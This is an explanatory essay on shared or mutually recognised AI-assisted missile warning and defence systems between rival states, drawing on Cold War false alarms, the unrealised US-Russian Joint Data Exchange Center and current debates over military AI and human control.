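# Shared AI Defence Systems and Mutual Recognition Between Rival States

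## What a shared defence system and mutual recognition would be

Shared defence systems and mutual recognition are two ways rival states might avoid a war none of them wants, as software takes over more of the work of detecting and responding to attacks. A shared system is a defence or warning system that rivals jointly own, staff or control. In the most far-reaching version, they all rely on a common AI, a single model whose assessments or actions they have all agreed to accept. Under mutual recognition, each state keeps its own system and accepts the other's as meeting agreed standards or sending trustworthy signals. Most writing on the subject concerns the United States, China and Russia, the three largest nuclear powers.

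In a hypothetical case, a spent rocket stage falls back into the atmosphere off the coast of state A during a month of tension with state B. A's automated missile defence cannot tell the stage from a warhead, and its operators have set it to fire when in doubt, so it launches two interceptors. B's satellites detect the heat of their engines above a military site in A, and B's software classifies them as missiles headed for B. Nothing has malfunctioned and nobody in A's government has given an order, but B's leaders have a few minutes to decide whether a war has begun.

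The same sequence can happen faster on computer networks. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, whose proposals appear in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), warned that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity and that the other country might retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Jiang proposes a military hotline so that one government could tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. But a hotline only helps if the other side answers. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls during the "spy balloon" incident of February 2023, and that an answer from Beijing can take days. With shared systems or mutual recognition, governments would do more to prevent such misunderstandings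 before a crisis starts.

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, divides a crisis of this kind into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. The initiation may be a technical fault or a government's decision, but the other state sees only the action and its effects, so it may be unable to tell a fault from an order. If the response also relies on AI-enabled weapons, they too may fail, and the crisis can escalate. Sisson adds that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of such a crisis. The case for either remedy therefore rests on how plausible the mechanism looks, and nobody can yet support it with a count of past events.

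### Warning, misperception and the security dilemma

An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and staff that detect a missile attack and report it to those who decide on a response. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's engine soon after launch. Ground radars pick up the missile once it rises above their horizon, and computers calculate where it came from and where it will land. Officers then judge whether the data make sense. They have only minutes to decide, because an intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour and one launched from a nearby submarine for much less. A false alarm is a warning of attack when no attack is under way.

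Misperception is a state's mistaken belief about what a rival is doing or intends. These two kinds of mistake need different remedies. B's software was wrong about where the rockets were going, and better data would have corrected it. In Jiang's network case, the intrusion is real and the victim is wrong only about the intention behind it, which no sensor records. Hardware often doesn't reveal intentions either. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese respondent to Sisson, notes that many missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both nuclear and conventional missions. Inadvertent escalation occurs when such mistakes lead states to take actions that widen a conflict without expecting them to.

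Some fear of a rival's defences involves no mistake about the facts. John Herz, an American political scientist, described the security dilemma in 1950. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025) explains that states have no higher authority to protect them and are unsure what others intend, so each takes measures to protect itself and all end up less secure. Missile defence is a standard example, because a shield too thin to stop a full attack might still stop the weakened retaliation of a country that has already suffered a first strike. China and Russia made this charge against Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, in a May 2025 joint statement that accused Washington of deliberately acquiring a "first strike" capability, as quoted in *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique* (Liang, 2025). A year later, the two governments again called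 the plan a threat to strategic stability, The Standard reports in *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans*. Washington describes the interceptors as protection for its own territory.

Diplomats usually respond to these problems with confidence-building measures, such as notifications, hotlines or inspections, which make a rival's conduct easier to read. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, calls them voluntary and non-binding, and distinguishes them from arms control because they don't limit weapons and have no enforcement or verification. States can therefore start and drop them easily. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, observe that a state can revoke one just to protest at a rival's behaviour. Some last anyway. After it invaded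 Ukraine, Russia kept sending the United States information about its missile launches through an exchange that dates from the Cold War.

### Five degrees of joining

Proposals to join warning and defence systems differ mainly in what crosses the border and in who then decides.

| Degree | What crosses the border | Who judges the warning | Who decides on a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifying launches | Date, launch site and impact area of planned launches | Each state | Each state |
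| Exchanging processed warning data | Computed tracks: time and place of a launch, direction, predicted impact | Each state | Each state |
| Assessing data jointly | Tracks, plus officers from both sides and their opinions | A joint centre | Each state |
| Intercepting jointly | Data precise and fast enough to aim by, and a share in the authority to fire | A joint centre or command | A joint command for interceptors; each state for retaliation |
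| Relying on one common AI | The model itself, with access to its training data, code and updates | The common AI | The governments that have agreed to follow it, or the AI |

Launch notification would have done little for B in the opening case, since A never planned to fire. But it might have helped A, because if the rocket's owner had announced the launch and the area where the stage would fall, A's staff could have expected an object there and told the defence system to ignore it.

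An exchange of processed data also covers unplanned launches. B's officers would see that A was tracking a falling object above its own coast, and would understand why two interceptors were rising towards it. The two sides would share processed data because raw sensor readings would reveal how capable their satellites and radars are. B would then have to trust A's computers to process the data correctly and A to report it honestly. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to set up a site for such an exchange, the Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, but never opened it.

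Joint assessment replaces separate national judgements with a shared one. Officers from A and B study one merged picture and report one conclusion to both capitals, which remain free to act on it or not. Sun suggests something similar, "joint situational awareness frameworks" that would help leaders tell whether a system failure or an activation signal has nuclear intentions behind it. A joint assessment centre would also need a rule for handling disagreement among its officers, which is likely to arise during a crisis.

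Under joint interception, the partners would also share decisions about the use of force. Two governments would not have time to consult while a warhead was falling, so they would have to agree beforehand which objects to shoot at, over whose territory, and who could call a halt. Washington and Moscow have discussed joint missile defence several times but have never built a joint system.

A common AI might only assess the falling stage and give both governments the same verdict, or it might also fire the interceptors itself. The advisory role fits more easily with what leaders have said in public. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But advice can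 amount to a decision when time is short. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania imagines an AI system that reports Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land that joins Poland to Lithuania, and offers several defensive options. With minutes to respond and no chance to verify the report, commanders might depend entirely on the AI's judgement, and their own role could become a formality. Whoever trains and updates a common AI would then hold much of the power that the treaty gives to governments.

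### Mutual recognition as the alternative

Mutual recognition is an alternative to the last three arrangements in the table: joint assessment, joint interception and a common AI. It is compatible with launch notices and data exchange, because they also leave each state to run its own system and draw its own conclusions. The term is also used in trade, where one country accepts goods that another has tested under its own rules. Between military rivals, mutual recognition can take two forms, one used during an encounter and the other long before it.

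When one state's automated ship, aircraft or defence battery meets another state's forces, recognition relies on an agreed transmission or manoeuvre that shows what the machine is and what it is doing. In the opening case, A's battery might send a fixed-format message as it fires, stating that it is launching two defensive interceptors, giving the site and area, and confirming that no further launches will follow. Rules can back up these signals. Colin Kahl, an American respondent to Sisson, suggests that Washington and Beijing pledge to keep humans in control during routine encounters, such as air intercepts and the shadowing of ships, and to require a person's explicit authorisation for any use of weapons.

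In advance certification, each state uses tests to show, before any crisis, that its system meets a standard both have accepted. The other state treats the result as a reason to believe that the system will behave as described. Kahl proposes that the two countries start cautiously by exchanging their principles for testing military AI and the documents that describe the process, but no code. Shoker and colleagues would go further and share the results of evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and of red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. These results show how a model behaves while revealing less about how its makers built it. They are also useful after an accident, because if A has already disclosed a weakness in its defence software, B has more reason to believe A when it later says that this weakness caused the firing. Shoker and colleagues warn, however,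 that tests give only a partial view of a large model.

Certification also faces what Kahl calls a double-distinguishability problem, which tanks and missiles do not pose. The same AI software may be used in both civilian and military networks, and an outside observer can hardly tell a drone or satellite that runs AI from one that does not. Disclosing enough to settle the question might expose weak points to an enemy or help its spies, so each side has grounds to refuse. A signal at an encounter requires much less disclosure but is easier to fake.

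### Two opposed claims

Supporters of joining can argue that states misread each other only when they have different information. If both saw the same data, most of the errors in the opening case would disappear, because B would no longer have to guess what A saw or why A fired. B is also best placed to know whether a missile has left its territory, and in a joint centre its officers could tell A directly. Joint control would ease the security dilemma as well, since A could hardly use a shield to cover a first strike on B if B's officers shared the authority to fire it. With a common AI, there would no longer be two automated systems reacting to each other. The argument is weakest on intention, because B's officers also have the most reason to lie if B really has attacked, and A cannot tell from shared data when they are lying.

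The opposing claim is that joining the systems spreads failures. Two separate warning systems can check each other as long as they fail for different reasons. Suppose each raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the causes are unrelated, both will do so on the same day about once in a million days, so an alarm from both is strong evidence of a real attack. If both run the same flawed model, they can raise false alarms together as often as one would alone, so the second alarm adds almost no evidence. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Links between the systems can also carry a fault from one country to the other. When systems are tightly coupled, a failure in one part reaches another before anyone can step in, and a local error becomes a cascade. CNAS (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security, warns in general terms that once combat moves too fast for people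 to keep up, they may lose control of escalation and find a war harder to end.

At the lower degrees of sharing, the two claims conflict less than they seem to. Independent systems can check each other only if someone compares their results, which rivals cannot do without exchanging data. Data exchange allows this comparison and keeps the two systems separate, as long as people receive the foreign data and no machine acts on it automatically. With a common AI, there are no independent results to compare. The dispute is therefore sharpest over joint interception and a common AI, where the promised gain in shared understanding comes with shared software, shared commands and very little time to act.

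### Where the idea comes from

No government appears to have proposed a single AI defence system run by rivals. Governments have accepted much looser arrangements. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. AsiaOne noted that month that neither government had publicly endorsed the experts' wider proposals, such as Jiang's. Before the three-way summit in Shenzhen that November, RT's *SCMP* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a *South China Morning Post* article, raised the possibility of an agreement on the control of AI in nuclear arsenals. The leaders' declaration promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and contained no arms-control commitments, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt's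 *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The idea of a shared AI defence combines joint centres and shared interceptors, which come from the history of missile defence, with jointly run AI, which researchers and forum writers have proposed, usually for research rather than air defence. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes OpenSeek, an imagined laboratory that would recruit the best AI researchers from the United States and China and treat the leakage of ideas between them as an advantage. The forum post *Towards mutually assured cooperation* recommends centralised and transparent AI development under oversight, with a mechanism to slow or pause it during disputes. To adapt either plan to missile warning, its backers would have to add a way to get an answer within minutes and a rule for what happens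 when one partner suspects the other of attacking, neither of which a laboratory needs.

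## How warning systems produce false alarms and react to each other

A false alarm can start at any point between the sensor and the leader, and the later steps exist largely to catch mistakes made in the earlier ones. The American system of about 1980 is the best example of these steps, because a run of false alarms led the US Senate to ask two of its members to explain them. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how a warning travelled through the system.

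### From sensor to leader

Satellites make the first detections, and computers compare the infrared light in each one with the recorded signatures of earlier Soviet missiles. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar light, so engineers have to choose how sensitive to make the system. It may miss a launch if the sensitivity is too low, but too high a setting overwhelms officers with irrelevant detections.

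Radars then search for the object itself. Satellites detect heat and radars detect solid objects, so a natural event that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. Satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an intercontinental missile and the northern radars about 15, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Waiting for radar confirmation therefore used up about half the flight. An early radar network gave only three to seven minutes' warning of missiles launched from submarines near the coast.

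The data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States runs jointly with Canada from Colorado. NORAD's computers analysed it and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, a backup in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the newer submarine-warning radars also sent their data directly to all four posts. An officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's report of a submarine attack with the data from the sensors.

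If the data looked ambiguous, duty officers at the four posts joined a call known as a missile display conference. In the eighteen months to June 1980 they held 3,703 routine ones and another 147 to assess possible threats to North America. A more serious warning led to a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officers and started precautions such as sending up airborne command posts. There were four in the same period. The last level, a missile attack conference, would have included the president, and nobody had ever called one.

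One of the four concerned a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit in October 1979. A radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, reported it as a submarine-launched missile. State A's defences make nearly the same mistake in the hypothetical case of the falling rocket stage. The Pentagon called Colonel William Odom, a White House military assistant, at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that Odom later wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes" before impact.

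According to Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, the president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. That autumn Odom argued against a new war-plan option to launch missiles on electronic warning alone. In a memo published by the National Security Archive (2019), he wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show whether American missiles were under attack.

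The Russian system gives its duty officers less discretion. Ryabikhin (2019) explains in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that the system's computers set the threat level and pass it up automatically. The designers planned a visual channel, through which operators would judge the situation, but later removed it. They argued that experts had written and tested the algorithm, while an operator had less training and might be under emotional strain. Operators can still report separately that they think a warning is mistaken. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a "nuclear briefcase", and missile crews need codes from at least two of them.

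### Two computer faults in the United States

Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that shortly before nine on the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and both Pentagon command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the latter without the president aboard. Software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers had somehow reached the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and the incident became known by that name, but the National Security Archive calls this account a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that engineers could not reproduce the fault.

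In *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Odom forwarded to President Carter a report from Harold Brown, the defence secretary, who wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw within a minute that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but radars had detected no missiles and satellites had detected no launches. The officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to be confident of this. The check worked because sensor data reached the command posts without passing through the faulty display. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests but had not received the money. It got a separate test site after the alarm, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a GAO audit for Congress.

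The next serious fault was in the communications equipment. At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the next half hour from declassified papers. At 2:27 SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines, and a minute later NORAD gave the all-clear. Then SAC's display showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles, and at 2:37 the Pentagon's showed 200 submarine-launched missiles. A further reading showed 220 missiles that had already landed. The Pentagon's duty officer opened a missile display conference at 2:39 and raised it to a threat assessment conference ten minutes later. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific at 2:51, and SAC ended its alert at 2:58.

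A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other posts to test the lines, in the same format as a real attack warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos at random. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of outgoing messages. Hart and Goldwater found that all the posts rejected the data within minutes, because the sensors showed nothing and the numbers followed no plausible pattern and differed between posts.

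The alert still took half an hour to end. Hart and Goldwater say the Pentagon's officer called the threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Podvig considers this explanation far too generous. The timeline supports Podvig, since NORAD had already assessed the information as false at 2:40, and the conference still sent an aircraft up. Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment to find the fault, and the false missiles reappeared. SAC started its engines again and kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the conference ended.

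A famous story also probably dates from these alarms. Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other sensors showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. The time of the first call fits June much better, because the November alarm came in mid-morning.

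### Two misread signals in Moscow

Soviet satellites watched the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space. Just after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor. The system, which had begun operating the year before, reported five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the satellite bunker, judged the alarm false because he distrusted the new satellites and reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles. According to the magazine Physics Today, the ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. Forden estimates that this incident, like the other three, probably lasted less than ten minutes. The June 1980 incident fits that estimate only if it is counted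 as ending when officers stopped believing their screens.

Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Chatham House, a London research institute, makes a smaller claim: without Petrov's report, Soviet commanders might have issued a "preliminary command", readying the chain of command to carry a launch order. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched if the satellites had reported hundreds of missiles. But the alarm still had to pass at least three higher levels of command, and Soviet plans at the time called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. Chatham House and those who doubt that a launch would have followed can both be right, because a preliminary command is still a long way from a launch. Issuing one would have been dangerous, though, if the Americans had noticed it.

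On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had given notice, but the message never reached the radar crew at Olenegorsk in north-western Russia, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). To the crew, the rocket looked like an American submarine missile that might explode high in the atmosphere to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. They alerted Moscow, and within minutes President Boris Yeltsin had the nuclear briefcase, RealClearHistory's *An Almost Nuclear War By Accident* (2018) reports. Officers tracking the rocket then worked out that it was heading far out to sea (Blair 1997). Forden adds that Russia's satellites still covered the American missile fields around the clock and must have shown that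 no large attack was following.

Any judgment of how close this came to war depends partly on whether one believes Yeltsin. Forden writes that Russia was briefly "poised" to launch a full-scale attack. Common Dreams' *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (2015) stresses that relations were good that January, and argues that in a crisis Russia might have launched and the United States might have retaliated. Others doubted the story from the start. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* quotes a journalist at the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* who thought the rocket had been useful to the government, whose war in Chechnya had made its army look weak. The Independent's *How Boris saved the Kremlin* reports that some Western military observers in Moscow suspected Yeltsin had made up the story about using the briefcase.

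The evidence for an alert at the radar station is much stronger than the evidence that anyone considered launching. Yeltsin described tracking the rocket's path with the generals from beginning to end, and never mentioned preparing a strike. If the satellites were working as Forden believes, the leadership also had good reason to wait. A launch notice, the lowest degree of joining, would probably have prevented this alarm if it had reached the right people. It could not have prevented the other three alarms, because there was no launch to announce.

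### Two systems that behave as one

In all four incidents the alarm ended inside the country where it began. Paul Bracken, an American political scientist, explained in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) how an alert might spread from one superpower to the other. Each side's satellites, radars and listening posts watch the other's forces. When one side's forces go on alert, the other side's commanders take precautions, which the first side can then see. Bracken concluded that the two countries' warning and alert systems already behaved as one tightly coupled system, although nobody had designed it or was in charge of it.

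Suppose the bad chip of 1980 had failed during a crisis. SAC starts its bombers' engines, and Soviet listening posts pick up the radio traffic. Soviet commanders don't know about the chip, so they move mobile missiles out of their garrisons and send submarines to sea. American satellites photograph the movement. SAC now has real evidence that Soviet forces are preparing for something, and finding the broken chip would no longer be enough to reassure SAC. Inadvertent escalation happens through steps like these, each of which seems defensive and sensible to the people taking it.

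In June 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert in their own warning data and set off a "chain reaction". An official would not rule it out, and hoped that the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

The historical record shows individual steps in Bracken's chain. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. One seemed to be heading towards the United States, so American officers held a threat assessment conference. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter about the alarm of November 1979, calling it "fraught with a tremendous danger". But he wrote after American newspapers had reported the alarm, and it isn't clear whether Soviet intelligence had seen the alert itself.

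The most disputed example comes from November 1983, when some Soviet air units went on higher alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes a secret 1990 review, which concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations "on a hair trigger" that year. War on the Rocks (2021) presents the opposite case, based on a 1984 American intelligence estimate, that a government expecting a nuclear attack would have alerted far more than a few air units. Both sides accept that Soviet forces reacted to the exercise, but they disagree about how frightened Moscow was. Neither describes an American counter-alert that made the Soviet one worse, which Bracken's spiral would require.

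The incidents of June 1980 support one part of the argument, that alerts rise faster than they fall. SAC needed about two minutes to start its engines and much longer to stand down, even when everyone knew about the fault. If two such systems monitor each other, each may still be on alert when the other checks whether it has stood down. On Bracken's account, rivals cannot fully separate their systems as long as they can observe each other's forces. But they can explain their alerts to each other or agree to respond more slowly.

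### What AI changes

Automation in nuclear warning is old. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, note that militaries have for decades used rule-based programs in nuclear operations, which follow if-then instructions written by people. Machine learning instead infers its rules from examples, and governments say little about how far it has entered their warning systems. Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, saw no evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its command systems, but expected it to arrive indirectly, through intelligence sensors, conventional weapons and software that helps staff write assessments. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to add AI tools to their nuclear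 command systems. The head of US Strategic Command, SAC's successor, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up decisions but keep it under human authority.

AI could help steady decisions by leaving people more of the available time to think. In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins (2025) writes that an American president may have less than 20 minutes to decide. If software can combine satellite, radar and intelligence data in seconds, people can spend less of that time working out what has happened. Software can also monitor more places at once and connect information held in different offices. In 1995, for example, it might have matched the radar track at Olenegorsk to the Norwegian notice. Horowitz and colleagues agree that well-used automation could reduce accidents and give people more time. But that extra time disappears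 if governments use faster analysis to respond sooner, as Higgins also warns.

The first drawback of using machine learning in warning systems is that it introduces new errors. No country with a warning system has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so developers have no real examples to train a model on. They have to use simulations, and something may then happen that nobody simulated, as it did in 1983. Ryabikhin makes the same point about Russia's existing algorithms, which are based on models of what an enemy might do and cannot include every natural event.

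People may also defer to the machine, which is known as automation bias. Podvig observes that in 1980 officers gave great weight to a display of random numbers while their own sensors showed no attack. If the screen showed an AI assessment instead, calling NORAD might not help, because the staff there might not know how the program had reached it. The faulty chip in 1980 was also easy to catch because it produced numbers that made no sense. A mistaken AI assessment would probably be more coherent, like the 1979 test scenario, which was designed to resemble an attack.

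Combining sensor data can make false alarms harder to catch. Officers caught both American faults by comparing the display with separate sensor feeds, which they could not do if a model merged everything into a single verdict and the separate feeds were no longer available. Higgins therefore recommends keeping independent sources for checking the AI's conclusions and using several algorithms trained on different data. Shanahan worries that leaders may not know when AI has shaped the intelligence they receive.

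AI may also shorten the time available to respond to an attack, even though it is supposed to save time. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes hypersonic gliders that use AI to steer around sensors and defences. Radars detect them later than ordinary missiles, which could cut the traditional warning time from 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten.

The same article nevertheless argues that AI will have little effect on the nuclear decision itself. Political leaders will not hand over the most important choice of their careers, and the Chinese system reserves it for one man. Militaries also have little use for AI there, because nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have mostly chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. Podvig reaches a similar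 view because he thinks the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it matter more than the technology. If planners assume that an attack could come at any minute, their checklists will reflect that assumption whatever computer they use.

This is persuasive about who gives the order, but it addresses less fully what that person will believe at the time. No computer had authority to launch anything in 1979 or 1980, but false data still sent fighters into the air and bomber crews to their cockpits. An AI that only describes the situation could trigger the same response, and a rival watching those aircraft could not know that a program had made a mistake.

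## Exchanging warning data

American officers ended the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by checking a faulty display against sensors that didn't feed it. If rivals exchanged warning data, each could also check its own warnings against the other's satellites and radars. The United States and Russia tried this for a few weeks around New Year 2000, although the United States supplied nearly all the data. The permanent centre planned for Moscow never opened.

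Russia needed the data more than the United States did. The Congressional Budget Office's *Improving Russia's Access to Early-Warning Information* (1998), a study for the US Senate, estimated that Russian satellites watched the American missile fields for less than 17 hours a day, even if all of them worked perfectly. Several had drifted far from their original orbits. Other Russian satellites in fixed positions above the Earth could not see large areas of ocean from which American submarines could strike. Washington also had reason to care about these gaps, because Russia might mistake something harmless for an attack and fire at the United States.

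### The Year 2000 centre

Computers that stored a year as two digits might read 2000 as 1900. American officials did not expect this error to launch a missile, but they thought it could make a Russian warning satellite send false data or shut down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*. The two governments therefore set up a temporary centre at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado, near NORAD's command post inside Cheyenne Mountain. John Steinbruner's *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* records that eighteen Russian officers worked there with American colleagues from 21 December 1999 to 16 January 2000.

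The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* reported that each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators. They watched launch data from NORAD around the clock. If a launch appeared anywhere in the world, the officers were to discuss it and report to Moscow over a dedicated secure telephone line. If Russia's own system malfunctioned, duty officers there could use the same line to ask their colleagues in Colorado what the American sensors showed.

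The crews could share seven facts about a launch: when and where it started, its direction, when and where it would land, the type of booster, and whether there was more than one missile. NORAD processed the data before the crews saw it and kept the raw readings inside Cheyenne Mountain. American officials had originally wanted to combine data from both countries' systems. Russia refused to supply any electronic data because it would have shown the Americans the strengths and weaknesses of the Russian system. Russian officers could still pass on information by telephone.

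Before New Year the crews detected three Russian Scud missiles fired at Chechnya, although these flew less than 500 kilometres, the minimum range the monitoring agreement covered. The date change then passed without serious trouble, and both sides reported getting on well. The centre showed that Russian and American officers could watch the same data and use an agreed procedure for reporting it. But they never had to resolve a real alarm there, so the centre provides little evidence of what they would have done if one government had suspected the other of attacking. Russia had already broken off the planning talks for months in the spring of 1999 to protest NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia.

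### What the Moscow centre would have shared

On 4 June 2000 Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed the *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2000), which provided for a permanent site, the Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC). An American and a Russian would have headed the centre with equal rights, and officers from both countries would have worked joint shifts. Unlike the crews in Colorado, these officers would have received electronic data from both countries' warning systems.

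Article 3 lists the launches each side would have had to report. They include all American and Russian intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, the two countries' shorter-range ballistic missiles, and every space launch. The two sides would also have reported other countries' missiles that posed a direct threat or might cause a misunderstanding. Each side could choose to report other events, such as falling spacecraft and experiments near the Earth that might disturb warning equipment. In the hypothetical case, state A's falling rocket stage would probably have come under this voluntary part. The article doesn't mention interceptors, which alarmed state B.

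Under Article 5, a report on a missile would have given the launch time, the general class of missile, the launch area, the direction of flight, and the expected time and area of impact. Under Article 4, neither side would have said which satellite or radar made the detection, and both would have sent processed information instead of raw sensor data. They would have sent it in "near real time, if possible".

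In the planned format Steinbruner describes, times would be exact to the minute, launch positions to within about two kilometres, and directions to the degree. At a range of 10,000 kilometres, a one-degree difference in direction moves the landing point by about 110 kilometres, so the direction alone could not show whether a missile was heading for a capital city or a missile base some way outside it. The negotiators put off deciding how accurate the separate estimate of the impact area should be. Steinbruner concludes that an impact point calculated from the other figures would be too crude for commanders to use.

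The reports would have given no margins of error either. If a Russian radar's track differed slightly from the American report, officers could not easily have told whether the two systems were tracking the same object. The format also distinguished only between single and multiple launches, so a JDEC report would have described the five missiles that Petrov doubted in 1983 in the same way as five hundred.

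Washington withheld some of its warning data to protect its satellites. The Congressional Budget Office explained that a country that knew enough about the satellites' limits might plan a surprise attack around them. The United States already filtered the data it sent its allies to hide such weaknesses, and Russia would have received essentially the same information. According to Steinbruner, the American negotiators sincerely considered this offer a major gesture of good faith.

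### Tax, liability and politics

The memorandum left taxes and liability unsettled. Article 9 split the costs equally but postponed decisions on taxes and customs duties until the two sides had settled the centre's design. Article 15 banned construction until they had agreed who would pay for damage or injury. Bleek (2002), in *U.S., Russia Issue Statement on Strategic Cooperation*, reported that construction had stalled because the governments disagreed over exempting American contractors in Russia from tax and liability. In May 2002, Putin and the new American president, George W. Bush, promised to try to open the centre.

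Two nuclear powers could probably have settled a contractor's tax bill if they had badly wanted to. Money was hardly the obstacle, since the temporary centre in Colorado had cost $4.5 million. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that sharing filtered satellite data would cost about $5 million over five years and $200,000 a year after that.

Steinbruner gives more weight to politics. Clinton and Boris Yeltsin first agreed to share launch data in September 1998, after little preparation, when Clinton faced impeachment and Yeltsin's health was failing. By June 2000 the two countries were deadlocked over American plans for a national missile defence, which would have required changes to the 1972 treaty restricting such defences. The JDEC gave Clinton and Putin something they could sign. Bush took office in January 2001 wanting missile defences and distrusting Clinton's agreements, and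 put the JDEC under review. When Bush met Putin that June, the building for the centre stood empty on an overgrown lot in Moscow.

The open articles made it easy to let the project lapse, because neither government had to reject it. A permanent centre on Russian soil needed continuing agreement about buildings, contractors and visiting staff, and the memorandum would expire after ten years unless both sides extended it. The Colorado centre had avoided these problems because it used an American building and American data and ran for only a few weeks.

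### Helping Russia build its own satellites

The United States could also have helped Russia improve its own sensors. The Congressional Budget Office compared data-sharing with four such options and found that, in general, the quicker the remedy, the less control Russia would have over it and the less Russia would trust it. Moscow could start receiving American data within about a year. But the data would pass through American ground stations first, so Russian leaders might doubt that they would receive a warning if the United States itself attacked.

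The cheapest of the four options, at about $1 million, was to let Russia buy Western sensors and processors, but Russian institutes short of money might not have used them. Paying the scientists' salaries as well would have raised the cost to $60 million. The United States could have paid for a complete system, including the launches, for $1.34 billion.

The remaining option was to spend $190 million on a joint research project called the Russian-American Observation Satellite (RAMOS). Two satellites, positioned far apart, would watch the same missile in infrared light, and computers would combine the two views to work out its path in three dimensions. As soon as the rocket's engine stopped, Steinbruner expected, this would give an accurate estimate of where a warhead would land. The satellites would also study the backgrounds that missiles appear against, such as sunlit clouds.

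RAMOS would have revealed little about existing American satellites, because the two countries would have developed the new technology together. But the Congressional Budget Office thought Russia was unlikely to turn the research into a working warning satellite within ten years, so the project could not have closed the gaps of the late 1990s. The two countries never launched the RAMOS satellites.

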